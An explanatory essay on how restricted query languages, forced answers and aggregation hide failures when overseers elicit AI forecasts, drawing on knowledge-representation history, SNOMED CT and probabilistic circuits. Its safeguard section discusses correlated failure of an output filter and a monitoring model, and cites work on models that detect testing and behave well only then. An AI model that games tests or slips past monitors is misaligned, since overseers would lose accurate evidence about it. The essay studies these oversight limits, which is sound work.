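# What restricted questions hide when we elicit forecasts and preferences from AI

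## Why overseers limit their questions, and what it means for a failure to be invisible

Eliciting forecasts and preferences from an AI system means asking it questions and recording the answers in a form that someone can act on. A forecast is usually a probability, such as a 7% chance that some event happens by 2040. A preference is a ranking or a choice, such as a judgement that one draft reply is better than another. Developers already train AI models on preferences from other AI models, and traders have begun to use AI forecasts to place bets.

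Any such arrangement has four parts. The overseer is the person, company, regulator or automated process that needs answers to make a decision, such as whether to release a model or which of two safety measures to fund. The AI system, which may be one model or several hundred, answers the overseer's questions. The query language is the set of questions the overseer may ask and the forms of answer it accepts. A very small query language might allow only "How likely is this event?" and accept only a single percentage. Aggregation combines many answers into one result, such as a price, a ranking, a reward or a verdict. The simplest example is taking an average.

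AI forecasts are now worth asking for because they are about as good as the best human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Ranked individually, professionals still held the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds likely parity, on a separate benchmark.

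The price has changed even more than the quality. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and got an answer in five minutes for $8. He estimates that the same job would take a human team weeks of research and cost tens of thousands of dollars. He expects businesses, political consultants and defence analysts to start using AI forecasters.

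### What unlimited questions would cost

Even at $8 and five minutes per answer, an overseer can't practically ask for everything. Suppose there are thirty events, each of which either happens or does not. The probability of one event by itself is a marginal probability, and asking for all thirty marginals would cost $240 and take two and a half hours. The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of the thirty events. There are 2³⁰ combinations, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, the last one follows from the rest, so the overseer would need to ask for 1,073,741,823 numbers. That would cost about $8.6 billion and take more than ten thousand years.

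Instead of listing every probability, the AI system could give the overseer a compact description of its beliefs, and the overseer could compute any probability when needed. The difficulty would then be the work of computing each probability rather than the number of answers.

Suppose the overseer may ask for the probability of any statement built from the events with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose also that the system has the simplest possible beliefs and treats the events as independent fair coin flips. The probability of a statement is then the number of combinations of outcomes that make it true, divided by the total number of combinations. With thirty events, a computer can check every combination. Each additional event doubles the work, so brute-force counting is infeasible with three hundred.

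Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size n, like n² or n³ rather than 2ⁿ. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution quickly, whether or not we can find one quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but no known method finds such a group significantly faster than trying all the groups.

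A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Deciding whether any combination of events makes a statement true is NP-hard, so deciding whether the statement's probability is above zero is too. Computing the exact probability requires counting those combinations, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. A count also answers the yes-or-no question, so counting is at least as hard as deciding, and probably much harder. Toda's theorem, which Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), reduces a whole hierarchy of problems above NP to counting.

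These labels imply that no fast method exists only if we also assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. That question was still open on 3 December 2026. The November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP settled an algebraic analogue. It shows that computing the permanent of a matrix, which is a #P-hard function, takes more than polynomially many operations if only addition and multiplication are allowed. Ordinary computers can use other operations, and Fortnow notes that we still do not know whether they can compute #P functions in polynomial time.

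Hardness results that rest on a different assumption have fared worse. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some true/false assignment satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. A stronger version, SETH, makes a similar claim about longer conditions. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that one could not be completely confident of SETH but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted both hypotheses. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm decides such problems, and even counts their solutions, in time that grows like 2^(n·log log n/√(log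 n)), up to constants and a polynomial factor.

That is only slightly less than exponential. If we ignore constants and use base-2 logarithms, the factor multiplying n falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. The algorithm brings nothing new for other NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the solvers people already use. So proofs that a query is NP-hard or #P-hard still stand, but a proof that relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis no longer shows that a query needs exponential time, though it may.

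Computational hardness concerns the worst case, and good solvers handle many large instances easily. An overseer who permits hard queries may well get answers on most days, but has no guarantee that they will arrive in time. This makes it difficult to build a system that must produce a price or a reward every second. Designers therefore tend to restrict the query language, so that it can express less but queries can be answered faster. Prediction markets do the same when they limit the bets a trader may place.

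### Two safeguards

The least demanding restriction is to ask only for marginal probabilities. To see what this can hide, suppose an AI developer relies on two safeguards against a harmful action, such as a filter on the model's outputs and a second model that monitors the first. The harm occurs only if both fail. The overseer asks a forecaster how likely each safeguard is to fail on a given attempt, and the forecaster answers 1% for each.

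From these two numbers the overseer can conclude very little about the harm. The chance that both safeguards fail cannot exceed 1%, because it cannot exceed the chance that one of them does. It can be as low as zero. Every value in between is consistent with the answers:

| | Never fail together | Independent | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Only the filter fails | 1% | 0.99% | 0% |
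| Only the monitor fails | 1% | 0.99% | 0% |
| Neither fails | 98% | 98.01% | 99% |
| Answer about the filter | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Answer about the monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 attempts. The harm gets past both once in 10,000 attempts if the failures are independent, but once in 100 if a single weakness defeats both. A forecaster who believes the failures are independent and one who believes in the shared weakness will both honestly answer "once in 100" when asked about each safeguard separately.

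The gap between independent and correlated failure widens as safeguards are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they are perfectly correlated, this happens once in ten. An overseer who knew only the ten individual probabilities could not tell whether the system had ten layers of protection or, in effect, one.

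Real safeguards seem to lie some way towards the shared-cause end. In a theoretical analysis that measured no failure rates, Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. Experiments in software engineering provide stronger evidence. Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and again found substantial common failure. These results don't establish how often any particular filter and monitor fail together, but they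 are a good reason not to assume independence by default.

An overseer with a long record of attempts could tell whether the safeguards fail independently or from a shared cause. In 300 attempts, both safeguards should fail together about three times if the cause is shared, and almost certainly never if they are independent. For a harm that must not happen even once, no such record will exist, so the overseer has to rely mostly on the forecaster's answers.

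### Indistinguishable systems and invisible failures

More generally, call two systems indistinguishable if they give the same answer to every question in the query language. Indistinguishable systems form a group, and an overseer who can only ask permitted questions can learn at most which group a system belongs to. For systems whose answers vary from one occasion to the next, *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines two hypotheses about a system as equivalent under a test if they imply the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could observe. Repeating the test doesn't help tell them apart, because it only gives a better estimate of probabilities that are the same under both hypotheses.

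Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns models that can detect signs of testing and adjust their behaviour in response. If such a model behaves well in a finite test, this shows only that it belongs to the group of models that behave well in that test. The two forecasters above show that the same problem can arise without such a model, since neither was hiding anything and the overseer did not ask.

A failure is invisible when a group contains both failing and sound systems. What counts as failing depends on the overseer's purpose. If the overseer only wants to know how often to repair the filter, the restriction doesn't matter, because the marginal probability is enough. But if it wants to know how often harm gets through, the same probability fits both a safe arrangement and one a hundred times more dangerous. Tests and restricted questions remain useful for every failure that changes an answer,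 as Santos-Grueiro also stresses.

Failures become invisible in three ways, each with its own remedy. The two safeguards are a case of a *missing question*, where no permitted question separates the sound system from the failing one. The obvious remedy is to ask more questions, and here one more ("How likely is it that both fail?") would be enough. Adding questions can split a group but never merge two. The remedy may take many questions, though. With thirty events, asking about every pair adds 435 questions to the original thirty, and some differences would still be hidden. Suppose three events each have a 50% chance, and the third happens exactly when both or neither of the first two happen. Any two of them look like unrelated coin tosses. But all three happen together 25% of the time, twice as often as for three unrelated coins, and no question about a single event or a pair would reveal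 this.

Sometimes the overseer asks the right question, but the reply format hides the difference between two systems. This can happen with a *forced answer*, which is a definite reply required from a system whose belief or preference is not definite. One forecaster might have years of records that put the filter's failure rate at 1%, while another might know next to nothing and consider anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable. If the form has room for only one number, both may enter 1%. More questions of the same type would only produce more single numbers, so the overseer needs to accept a different kind of answer, such as a range or "I don't know".

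The remaining possibility is a *discarded difference*, where the answers differ but aggregation removes the difference before anyone acts on it. Two forecasters who both say 1% have an average of 1%, and so do two who say 0.1% and 1.9%. The second pair's disagreement might have been worth investigating, but an overseer who sees only the average won't know it exists. Aggregation can merge groups but never split them, so no later step that uses only the result can recover what was lost. Wilson's results show how much the choice of aggregation rule can matter. The team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 behind, even though the larger pool also contained the better forecasts.

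### Paying for honest answers

The right incentives do not necessarily bring hidden information out. Forecasting contests and markets rely on proper scoring rules, payment rules under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting what it believes. The standard example is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The forecaster reports a probability r for an event, and the penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it does not.

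A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report, and the term (r − p)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. For a forecaster who believes 1%, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.0099. A report of zero raises it to 0.01, and a report of 10% raises it to 0.018. Not every plausible rule has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between report and outcome, a forecaster who believed 30% would do best to report zero.

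But a proper scoring rule rewards honest answers only to the questions the overseer asks. In the two-safeguard example, the expected penalty for the two honest answers totals 0.0198 whether the failures are independent or share a cause, because the expectation of a sum does not depend on how its parts are correlated. A forecaster who spent a month discovering the shared weakness would, on average, get the same score as if it had never looked.

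Even when the overseer adds the missing question, the reward for getting it right can be small. Suppose the true chance of a double failure is 1% and a forecaster reports 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Under the quadratic score, even a perfect forecaster would face an expected penalty of 0.0099. By the formula, the mistake adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, which increases that penalty by about 1%.

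## What knowledge representation learned from restricted languages

In the 1980s, computer scientists were building knowledge bases, which are collections of sentences about some subject that other programs can consult. They had to decide what people should be able to tell these systems and ask them. Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more people can express in such a system, the harder it becomes to answer questions correctly.

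Their argument starts from the purpose of a knowledge base, which is to give a program information about the world, not about which sentences are stored. If someone has entered "Joe is married to Sue" and "every married person is an adult", the answer to "Is Joe an adult?" should be yes, although nobody entered "Joe is an adult". So the service has to work out what the stored sentences imply and reply yes, no or unknown.

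First-order logic is the obvious language for representing knowledge. It adds "every" and "some" to "and", "or" and "not", and it defines implication exactly. A set of sentences implies another sentence if that sentence is true in every possible world where the whole set is true. But whether one first-order sentence follows from others is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. Dropping "every" and "some" makes the problem decidable but leaves it co-NP-complete, so a fast method exists only if P = NP.

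How much this matters depends on who or what is waiting for the answer. A mathematician might let a theorem prover run for months on an open problem. Levesque and Brachman contrasted this with a robot that has to determine whether it is raining, and where its umbrella is, before it can act. If its query never returns, the robot is stuck. They concluded that a service other programs call automatically must be dependable in both its answers and the time it takes. A service that would probably do well on average was not enough, because nobody could describe the average case.

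They considered three responses to the problem and called all of them "pseudo-solutions", since no real solution can exist. Faster theorem provers and parallel hardware let the system answer more questions but don't guarantee an answer to the next one. With a time limit, after which the system replies "unknown", "we can guarantee getting an answer, but not the one we wanted". "Unknown" used to mean only that the stored sentences don't settle the question, but now it may also mean that the program ran out of time, which depends on the details of the program.

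The remaining option is to restrict the language of the stored sentences. The language can then no longer express some knowledge, but the system can give exact answers about the rest.

It is hard to tell whether a language is restricted enough just by looking at it. Levesque and Brachman compared two tiny languages for describing classes of things, FL⁻ and FL. Both can describe a person whose friends are all doctors, but only FL can describe a person whose *male* friends are all doctors. For each language, they studied how hard it is to decide whether one description subsumes another, meaning that everything that fits the second must also fit the first. For FL⁻ they gave a method whose running time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions. For FL they proved the problem co-NP-hard, although neither language contains "or" or "not" and the extra feature looks harmless. Researchers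 later compared many more languages in this way, in what they call a knowledge compilation map.

### What people can leave unsaid

Levesque and Brachman's central observation is that restricting a logical language limits what its users can leave unsaid. They wrote that the expressive power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid". In first-order logic, one can record that Bill or George is a parent of Sue without recording which, that Bill has a male cousin without naming him, or that John is not a student without stating what he is.

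An ordinary database can't express any of this. To read a table of university courses and their departments as a description of the world, we have to assume that different names refer to different courses and that the table lists every course (the "closed world assumption"). Then we can find out how many courses the computer science department offers by counting rows.

Suppose the table lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. Suppose we also know that at least one of csc148 and csc149 is a computer science course, and that csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. Then csc149 can't be a computer science course, so csc148 must be, and the department offers three. Counting rows would give two, because the table can't represent the extra facts.

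The same restriction forces definite answers. Suppose a clerk filling in a table of parents knows only that Bill or George is a parent of Sue. The clerk can enter Bill, George, both or neither. Under the closed world assumption a missing row means "no", so entering neither contradicts what the clerk knows. The other three tables are compatible with what the clerk knows, but each goes beyond it. The clerk therefore has to guess, and a clerk who guesses Bill produces the same table as one who knows it is Bill.

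Maps have this property too. A map can't show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which one. Similarly, a plastic model of a ship can't show only that the ship doesn't have two smokestacks and leave open how many it does have. A form that accepts a single percentage has the same limitation. A forecaster who thinks a filter's failure rate could be anything from 0.1% to 5% has to pick one number.

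### Doyle and Patil's reply

Doyle and Patil (1991) replied in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, drawing on experience with NIKL, a system with restrictions of this kind. They listed ordinary concepts that nobody could define in it. In the United States, a legally employable person is someone of employable age who is a citizen *or* a legal immigrant. An unemployed person is someone who does *not* have a job. Essential hypertension is high blood pressure with none of the known causes.

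People who need such concepts work around the language. Doyle and Patil describe what happened when researchers rewrote two medical programs in NIKL, one that explained treatments with the heart drug digitalis and one that explained disorders of the body's acid-base balance. Both programs relied on the same notion of cause, and their original versions could share software, including the part that generated English text. NIKL couldn't express everything they needed, so the people rewriting each program invented their own encodings outside the language, and the two programs were no longer compatible. Workarounds like these also leave an overseer unable to use the permitted questions to examine part of what the system relies on.

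The other workaround is to enter a concept as a *primitive*, a name without a full definition. The system then can't infer what belongs under it. If "cat" is a primitive, the system won't classify something with every property of cats plus the colour black as a black cat until someone states that it is a cat. Many everyday concepts have no exact definition and would be primitives in any language. But the restrictions add what Doyle and Patil call "fake" primitives, which have definitions that the language can't express. In the NIKL version of the acid-base program, the system could classify fewer than a third of the concepts, so any gain in speed from the restrictions applied only to that minority.

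NIKL also accepted some statements without using them, which shows that a language can accept a statement that affects none of its answers. A user could declare that "happy" and "unhappy" exclude each other and together cover all emotional states. The part of the program that compared definitions didn't use these declarations, so it found no difference between "unhappy" and "emotional state" and merged the two.

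Doyle and Patil's more fundamental objection is that worst-case time is the wrong measure of usefulness. Whatever response time a designer guarantees, some application will need a faster one. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time in theory but was quick in practice. A late answer usually loses its value gradually, so they would weigh the value of answers against the resources needed to produce them, as decision theory recommends. They want a system to act like a librarian, who can tell a researcher that a request will take a while and ask whether the researcher can wait. They would also let programs interrupt a slow query, and would limit the use of difficult features instead of banning them.

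The two sides agree that the trade-off exists and that no language suits every purpose, but they disagree about which failures to accept. That choice seems to depend on how the answers will be used. A training process that needs a reward for each of a million outputs, with nobody watching, can hardly do without a guarantee, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model can wait a day for a better answer.

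Neither paper dwells on how easy each kind of failure is to notice. An overseer can see that an answer is late and then wait, simplify the question or ask someone else, but nothing shows that a distinction is missing when the language can't express it. This favours Doyle and Patil where hidden failures are the main worry. Levesque and Brachman also object that time limits make "unknown" ambiguous. The system can partly fix this by using one reply for "the stored sentences don't settle this" and another for "time ran out", though it still can't predict which questions will get the second reply.

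### A terminology that could not contradict itself

SNOMED CT, a medical terminology, shows what a restriction can hide in a system that people depend on. Hospitals and researchers use its codes to record diagnoses, procedures and much else. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries use SNOMED CT and that its December 2025 edition has over 378,000 concepts.

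Nobody could reliably place so many concepts in a hierarchy by hand, so the editors write definitions in a description logic, a restricted language for defining classes. A program called a classifier then works out which concepts are kinds of which others. The editors chose a logic called EL, in which they can combine classes with "and" and define a class by a relation to some member of another class, as in "a disorder located in the brain". EL has no "or" and no "not".

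Unlike a database, EL doesn't treat a missing statement as a denial, so its users can leave a great deal unsaid. But they can't rule anything out. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) gives the hypothetical example of a concept placed under both Procedure and Body structure. Nothing can be both an operation and a part of the body, so a human reader would see the mistake at once. A classifier could find it too if the editors had stated that the two classes are disjoint, meaning that they have no members in common. (The paper prints "disjunction", which is the logical term for "or".) EL can't express disjointness, so the classifier would miss the mistake.

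Kazakov, Krötzsch and Simančík point out in *The Incredible ELK* that EL is too weak to express any inconsistency. In a world with only one object, which belongs to every class and stands in every relation to itself, every EL statement is true, so no set of EL statements can contradict itself. An overseer who asks whether an EL terminology is free of contradictions will therefore hear "yes" whether the terminology is perfect or was filled in at random.

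### Disjointness is cheap and "or" is not

It would be natural to assume that this blind spot was the price of speed. It wasn't. Five years before Wei and Bodenreider's paper, Baader, Brandt and Lutz (2005), in *Pushing the EL Envelope*, had described an extension called EL++, which adds a class with no members, written ⊥. Editors can then state that two classes are disjoint by stating that anything in both belongs to the empty class:

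Procedure ⊓ Body structure ⊑ ⊥

Here ⊓ means "and", and ⊑ means "is a kind of". Baader and colleagues proved that classification in EL++ still takes only polynomial time.

For each class, their method keeps a list of the classes known to contain it. Each list starts with little more than the class itself. The program then applies a fixed set of rules until none of them adds anything. One rule adds D to a list if the list contains both A and B and the terminology includes A ⊓ B ⊑ D. The list for the misplaced concept contains Procedure and Body structure, so this rule adds ⊥, which shows that the concept can have no members.

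With n classes, the program keeps n lists of at most about n entries each. It never removes an entry, so it can make at most about n² additions. Its records of relations between classes are similarly limited in size. The program never has to work out the consequences of one assumption and then go back and try another.

Baader and colleagues proved that adding "or" to EL makes classification EXPTIME-complete, and so does adding "not", even if it applies only to single class names. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, whether or not P = NP. A single statement of the form "every A is a B or a C" is enough to cause this difficulty. The statement applies to every A, so the choices can multiply. This weakens Doyle and Patil's suggestion that a small number of short "or" statements might be harmless, at least for worst-case guarantees in languages like EL. Designers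 who want to keep the guarantee can replace such statements with the nearest ones that a fast language can express, as in Horn approximation, but they have to accept some error.

The problem in the Sue's parents example also arises when EL++ lets editors refer to numbers. Baader and colleagues found that, to keep classification fast, the permitted comparisons between numbers must be *convex*, meaning that whenever some facts imply that one of several things is true, they must imply a particular one of them. Allowing both "at most zero" and "more than zero" breaks this condition, because every number is one or the other and the facts may not settle which. Classification then becomes EXPTIME-hard. So in the fast languages of this family, the facts never establish that one of several things is true without establishing which.

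*Pushing the EL Envelope Further*, by the same three researchers, examines another addition, which lets editors state what kind of thing a relation may point to. Classification still takes polynomial time if these statements meet a certain condition on their form, but becomes undecidable without that condition.

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, later based OWL 2 EL, a restricted version of its OWL language for such terminologies, on the EL family. OWL 2 EL includes the empty class, so it can state that two classes are disjoint. Kazakov and colleagues built ELK, a classifier for a large part of OWL 2 EL, which processed the whole of SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds on a four-core computer.

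Besides disjointness, SNOMED CT's editors unnecessarily went without the rule that a part of a part is itself a part, which they couldn't state in EL. By this rule, a finger is part of the arm because it is part of the hand, which is part of the arm. *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, by Baader, Schulz and colleagues, describes the workaround, which used three concepts for each body part. For the hand, these are the entire hand, any proper part of it, and "hand structure", which covers both. If an editor links "injury to finger" to the *structure* of the finger, the classifier correctly files it under injuries to the hand. But if an editor links "amputation of finger" the same way, the classifier wrongly files it under amputations of the upper limb.

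EL++ can express the rule about parts directly, so the two additional concepts are unnecessary, and classification was faster without them in experiments. Because of the restriction, the editors lost accuracy and saved no time, much as Doyle and Patil would have predicted. Even so, *What is the abdomen?* (2021) describes SNOMED CT as still using the threefold scheme, though with definitions that state the part-whole relations explicitly, so that "liver structure" means all or part of an entire liver.

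SNOMED CT now uses the OWL 2 EL profile, so disjointness statements no longer require a richer language. These statements catch mistakes only where editors have written them. "Or" and "not" are still unavailable. Schulz, Markó and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Formal representation of complex SNOMED CT expressions*, found that EL can't properly express concepts such as "concussion without loss of consciousness".

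Adding "not" to SNOMED CT may slow classification much less in practice than in theory. Hausam Consulting's *Still Searching for the Holy Grail of SNOMED CT Classification?* reports initial tests of Konclude, a classifier for richer logics, on a version of SNOMED CT with "not" added. Konclude ran about as fast as classifiers built for EL. The testers had not yet tried heavier, more realistic use of the new features, where I would expect any trouble to appear.

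### Links that nobody entered

Wei and Bodenreider investigated why the classifier had missed two mistakes that human reviewers had found among SNOMED CT's specimen concepts. A richer language would not have helped with these errors.

The first concerned "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample", which SNOMED CT listed as two separate kinds of specimen. An expert judged that the amputation specimen is a kind of excision sample, because amputation is a kind of excision. But the hierarchy of procedures had the same gap, listing amputation and excision as separate kinds of surgical removal. Because the definitions of the specimens refer to the procedures, the two omissions were consistent with each other.

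When Wei and Bodenreider added the missing link between the procedures to their own copy, the classifier automatically moved the specimen to the right place. Its earlier inferences had also been valid, but the sentences it drew them from lacked that link.

Searching for contradictions cannot reveal an omission like this, however expressive the language, because deleting a sentence from a terminology that has no contradictions cannot create one. Disjointness statements can therefore help editors find some incorrect links, but not missing ones.

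The second mistake was a duplicate. "Leukocyte specimen" and "white blood cell sample" mean the same thing, but an editor had marked the first as a primitive, so the classifier couldn't infer that they were equivalent. Once Wei and Bodenreider marked it as fully defined, the classifier found the match. This resembles Doyle and Patil's fake primitives, except that EL could express the definition and the editor hadn't declared it complete.

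The reviewers found both errors with a method that sorts concepts into small groups by the types of relation in their definitions. An expert who reads a short list of supposedly separate specimens has a good chance of noticing that one is a kind of another. The method relies on the expert's medical knowledge and directs the expert to places where a missing link is easy to see.

Such omissions can greatly change the answers people get. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, searched the health records of about 7 million Americans. SNOMED CT did not list osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee, so a search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients. With the link, it would have found 660,907. Nothing in the results showed that 93% of the patients were missing. Other missing links had little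 effect, such as one for infected blisters that hid only 77 of 29,885 patients.

Editors often repair these gaps when someone points them out. Of 812 missing links experts had confirmed in earlier studies, 368 were no longer missing in the September 2023 edition. But many more probably remain. In one of those studies, a program proposed 3,228 missing links and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which suggests that nearly 2,900 were real omissions.

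SNOMED International, which owns and maintains the terminology, also tests each release with more than 200 scripts, which mainly check whether the files follow the required format and rules. Lee and colleagues instead had one experienced reviewer read every description and relation for 58 CT scan concepts in the Canadian edition. The reviewer found at least one potential problem in 38 of them. An editor had marked several of these as primitive although their definitions were complete, the same mistake that had hidden the duplicate leukocyte specimen.

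## Probability models built to answer some questions quickly

EL kept classification fast by limiting what editors could write. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares such limits across more than a dozen logical languages. The paper considers someone who will ask many questions about a statement built with "and", "or" and "not". It may be worth spending a long time translating that statement once into a form that makes every later question quick to answer.

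They compare these forms by compactness and by which queries each form can answer in polynomial time. One form is at least as compact as another if translating any statement from the other form into it makes the statement at most polynomially longer.

One way to represent the statement "an odd number of the thirty events happen" is to list every combination that makes it true, which takes 536,870,912 entries. An ordered decision diagram, a flow chart that checks the events one by one, needs only 59 decision points because it just has to track whether the count so far is odd or even. Both forms are quick to query relative to their size. Unrestricted formulas can be far more compact for other statements, but unless P = NP, none of the eight queries Darwiche and Marquis studied can be answered on them in polynomial time.

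Many useful forms lie between these extremes, and two conditions explain much of the difference. A form is *decomposable* if the parts joined by each "and" have no variables in common. This makes it quick to check whether a statement can be true, but not to count the combinations that make it true. A form is *deterministic* if no two alternatives joined by "or" can be true together. If a form meets both conditions, counting is also quick, because we can add up the counts for the alternatives without counting any combination twice. But some statements with a short decomposable form have no short form that is also deterministic.

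Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to list the queries they need and then choose the most compact language that answers them quickly. This suits an engineer with a fixed task, but an overseer may learn which query matters only after something has gone wrong, and a language chosen for the old queries may be slow for the new one.

### A circuit for the two safeguards

Probabilistic circuits apply the same idea to probabilities. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) describes them as networks with three kinds of node. Input nodes hold probabilities for one or a few variables, product nodes multiply their inputs, and sum nodes take weighted averages.

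Consider the filter and the monitor again. Suppose 98% of attempts to get past them are ordinary, and neither safeguard ever fails on those. The other 2% are skilled. Each safeguard fails on half of the skilled attempts, independently of the other. A circuit for these beliefs has one product node for each type of attempt and one sum node that combines them:

P(f, m) = 0.98 · A₁(f) · B₁(m) + 0.02 · A₂(f) · B₂(m)

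Here f is the outcome for the filter and m the outcome for the monitor. A₁ and B₁ give failure a probability of 0, and A₂ and B₂ give it 0.5. The chance that both safeguards fail is

0.98 × 0 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005.

To find the marginal probability that the filter fails, we would normally add up the joint probabilities for every outcome of the monitor. In the circuit we can instead replace both monitor inputs with 1, because the probabilities of the monitor's outcomes add up to 1:

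0.98 × 0 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.01.

So the filter fails once in 100 attempts, and by symmetry so does the monitor. They fail together once in 200 attempts, which is fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The conditional probability that the monitor fails when the filter does is 0.005/0.01, or one half.

The circuit's advantage over a full joint distribution grows with the number of variables. For thirty safeguards and the same two types of attempt, the circuit needs 61 numbers instead of 1,073,741,823, and computing any marginal takes a single pass through it. Its small size depends on the assumption that failures are independent within each type of attempt. Adding more types relaxes this assumption but makes the circuit larger.

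The shortcut for marginals depends on the circuit being *smooth* and *decomposable*. A circuit is smooth if all the inputs to each sum node cover the same variables, and decomposable if the inputs to each product node share no variables. For example, a product node that multiplies "the filter fails" by "the filter holds" is not decomposable, because both inputs depend on the filter. The product is always 0, since both can't be true, so its total over the filter's two outcomes should also be 0. But the shortcut adds up each input's values over those outcomes separately, which gives 1 for each input and a product of 1.

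A circuit is *deterministic* if, for any complete state of the variables, each sum node has at most one non-zero input. The safeguard circuit isn't, because both types of attempt contribute to the state in which neither safeguard fails. Its marginals are still correct, but the fast method for finding the most probable complete state can give the wrong answer, because it replaces each sum with a maximum. Suppose a sum node has three inputs with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first assigns probability 1 to state X, and the other two assign probability 1 to state Y. The method would choose X, which has a probability of 0.4, although Y has a probability of 0.6.

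| Query | Example | What makes it fast |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | How often does the filter fail? | Smooth and decomposable |
| Conditional | How often does the monitor fail when the filter does? | Smooth and decomposable |
| Covariance | Do the failures tend to occur together? | Smooth and decomposable |
| Most probable state | Which complete combination of outcomes is likeliest? | Smooth, decomposable and deterministic |
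| Kullback–Leibler divergence | How far apart are two forecasters' joint beliefs? | Two smooth, deterministic circuits that split their variables in the same way |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two models give to the same outcome. Peharz lists the matching split as the only condition for computing it. The usual method also needs determinism, because the logarithm of a sum can be separated into pieces only if exactly one term is non-zero.

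### Why a close approximation is also hard to build

A circuit gives exact answers, but only about the distribution it represents. Peharz warns that if that distribution differs too much from reality, the result is "garbage in, garbage out". Some distributions that other models describe compactly would need an exponentially large circuit. An overseer might hope to use a smaller circuit that is nearly right instead.

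Leland and Choi (2025) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that approximating an arbitrary distribution with a model that has tractable marginals is NP-hard for any permitted error below 1/4. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The result covers every type of model with tractable marginals, not just circuits.

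Their proof turns the approximation into a way of solving a problem already known to be hard. Take any statement and ask whether some combination of events makes it true. Add one new event, Y, and define a distribution that gives equal probability to

- every combination in which Y happens and the statement is true, and
- one extra combination, in which Y doesn't happen and all the other events do.

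If no combination makes the statement true, only the extra combination remains, so Y has probability 0. If m combinations make it true, Y has probability m/(m + 1), which is at least 1/2. An approximation within 1/4 must therefore put Y's probability below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. We could then distinguish the cases with a single marginal query. Since that query is fast, building the approximation must be the hard part.

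Leland and Choi also show that requiring determinism can make a circuit much larger. Their example uses an n × n grid of yes-or-no variables. A grid meets their condition if it has an odd number of rows in which the count of "yes" entries is divisible by 3, or an odd number of such columns. A decomposable circuit of size proportional to n² can represent a distribution over the grids that meet this condition, with one branch for the rows and another for the columns. But many grids satisfy both branches, which determinism forbids. Any circuit that is also deterministic must have size exponential in n, even if it is allowed an error of almost 1/16 in total variation distance. This result doesn't depend on whether P = NP. An overseer who wants the single most likely scenario as well as the marginals may therefore need a vastly larger model.

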